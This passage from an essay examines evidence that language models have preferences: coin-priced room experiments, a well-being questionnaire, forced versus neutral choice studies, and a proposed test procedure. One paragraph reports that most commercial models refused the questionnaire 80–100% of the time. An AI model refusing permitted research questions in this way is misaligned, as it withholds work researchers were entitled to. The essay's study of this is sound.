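The models then explored four rooms containing letters to read and answer. One room had letters about the topics that the model had said it liked. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and insulting criticism. After a tour of all four, the model could go where it wanted. In some sessions it had to pay to enter after reading four letters, and its favourite topics were the most expensive:

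| Room | Price of entry in some sessions | Reward for entry in others |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite topics | 20 coins | 2 coins |
| Coding problems | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Repetitive tasks | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Criticism | 2 coins | 20 coins |

Across 90 sessions, Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between what the models said they preferred and which rooms they chose, though these were stronger for some models and conditions than for others. The prices are meant to show how much a model cares, just as an animal's willingness to cross an unpleasant area shows how much it wants food. But this works only if the models want coins, and the experiment gave them nothing to buy except entry to the rooms. A model that ignores a reward of 20 coins may care strongly about its favourite topics or may not want coins.

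A second experiment used a questionnaire about well-being, with 42 statements on subjects such as autonomy and purpose in life. Tagliabue and Dung gave it to the three Claude models and an open model called Hermes 3, sometimes with irrelevant changes, such as asking the model to put a flower after every word or to pretend that it disliked cats. These changes generally altered the answers, although some patterns stayed the same. The experiment therefore mostly captured what the models would say in a given setting.

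*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) covers twenty models from ten providers and makes their choices matter a little more by having each model perform the task it chooses. In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, and they chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. They also preferred certain kinds of questions, including well-written ones and ones from people who seemed distressed, and different models tended to have similar preferences.

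Comparing tedious and creative tasks rules out a general tendency to do as little as possible, which would apply to both, but a difference in belief could still explain the result. A model may expect a reader to enjoy a long story but not a long list, and write what it thinks the reader wants. A model might also choose distressed people's questions because it cares about them, or because its training rewarded helping them. The paper defines a revealed preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, so the term applies whichever explanation is correct.

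### When a model may decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues make the model pick one of two options in their experiments. A CP-net can record that an agent is indifferent, or have no entry, but a forced choice turns both into a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how letting models also give a neutral answer affects the match between their stated and revealed preferences.

If a model may answer neutrally when asked about its general values, the preferences it does state match its forced choices in concrete cases much better. This suggests that many of the statements made without a neutral option expressed no real preference. If a model may also answer neutrally in the concrete cases, many models consistently choose "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between statements and choices falls to around zero or below.

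These models may have preferences about the concrete cases even when they answer neutrally, because a neutral answer is also a statement, and they may have been trained to avoid taking sides. Similarly, a Settlers player who says "it depends" when an opponent asks what she wants for her clay may know exactly what she wants. Still, the result shows that a correlation from forced choices isn't enough to establish how well a model's words match its preferences.

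### Reasons for and against attributing preferences

Tagliabue and Dung argue that if several independent measures agree under many conditions, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. Rankings with few cycles, choices that match earlier statements and similar results from different models all support this argument. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed a description of the outcome, and their predictions were better for larger models. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not cover this kind of evidence. If a model computes something like a utility and uses it to choose, we have a reason to prefer the explanation of its choices that includes this utility.

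The main difficulty is that the measures may not be independent, since the same training shaped the program that produces both the statement and the choice. A model that has learned to present itself as curious about consciousness will say that it likes the subject and also open the letters about it. Actors who play a character well are just as consistent. Agreement between models has a similar problem, since developers train them on much of the same text. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this shared text is why larger models' rankings become more alike.

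Training also weakens the default assumption that a speaker is sincere. When Tagliabue and Dung looked for models to answer the questionnaire, most of the commercial ones they tried refused up to 80–100% of the time. They attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves as having feelings. They argue that a trained denial of feelings is no evidence that a model lacks them, just as a trained claim to be suffering would be no evidence that it suffers. In both cases, the training explains the statement whether or not it is true.

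How much this matters depends on what we mean by a preference. If preferences are patterns of choice, a pattern explained by training can still be a preference, just as a man whose parents taught him to like olives still likes them. Someone who takes preferences to be mental states needs evidence that the model compares the options and chooses because of that comparison. Tagliabue and Dung say that their results are not strong evidence for preferences in this more demanding sense. The weaker sense is often enough for predicting what a model will do, if the pattern holds outside the experiment.

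### A procedure for testing a claim

To test a claim that a model prefers writing stories to sorting lists, we should first ask the model which task it prefers, using several wordings and allowing a neutral answer, and then let it do the task it chooses. If the choice is stable, three further changes to the test help identify the attitude behind it.

1. Vary the belief. Tell the model in some trials that the user needs the sorted list and will delete the story, and in others the opposite. If its choice follows what the user needs, it prefers to be useful and chose stories only as a means. If it keeps choosing stories, that explanation fails. As with Ann and the forecast, we also have to check that the model believed us, for example by asking it to predict what the user will do with the text.

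2. Vary the audience. Ask on behalf of a novelist, an accountant and the model's developer, and compare the answers with its choices when nobody asks about preferences. A claim to love stories that it makes only to the novelist is a commitment towards one audience, like the praise of C that A offered only when C could hear. A new audience can also change what the model believes about the task, so we should change one thing at a time.

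3. Satisfy the preference. Let the model write a story and then offer the same choice again. An intention to write one story ends when the story is finished, whereas a preference for writing stories can persist. If the model switches to lists, it may have had only the intention, or a preference that fades for a while, as Clara's did after six hours of skiing. We should repeat the trial without showing the model its earlier work, because a language model tends to continue the kind of text it has just seen. Tagliabue and Dung's models received a record of up to 100 of their own actions at every step, so some of them may have stayed in a room partly for this reason.

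If the model still chooses stories after all three changes, we can predict its choices from a ranking without mentioning the user, the audience or an unfinished plan. We still have to assume that it tends to choose what it ranks higher. Without that assumption, the same results also fit a model that prefers lists but always chooses the option it ranks lower.
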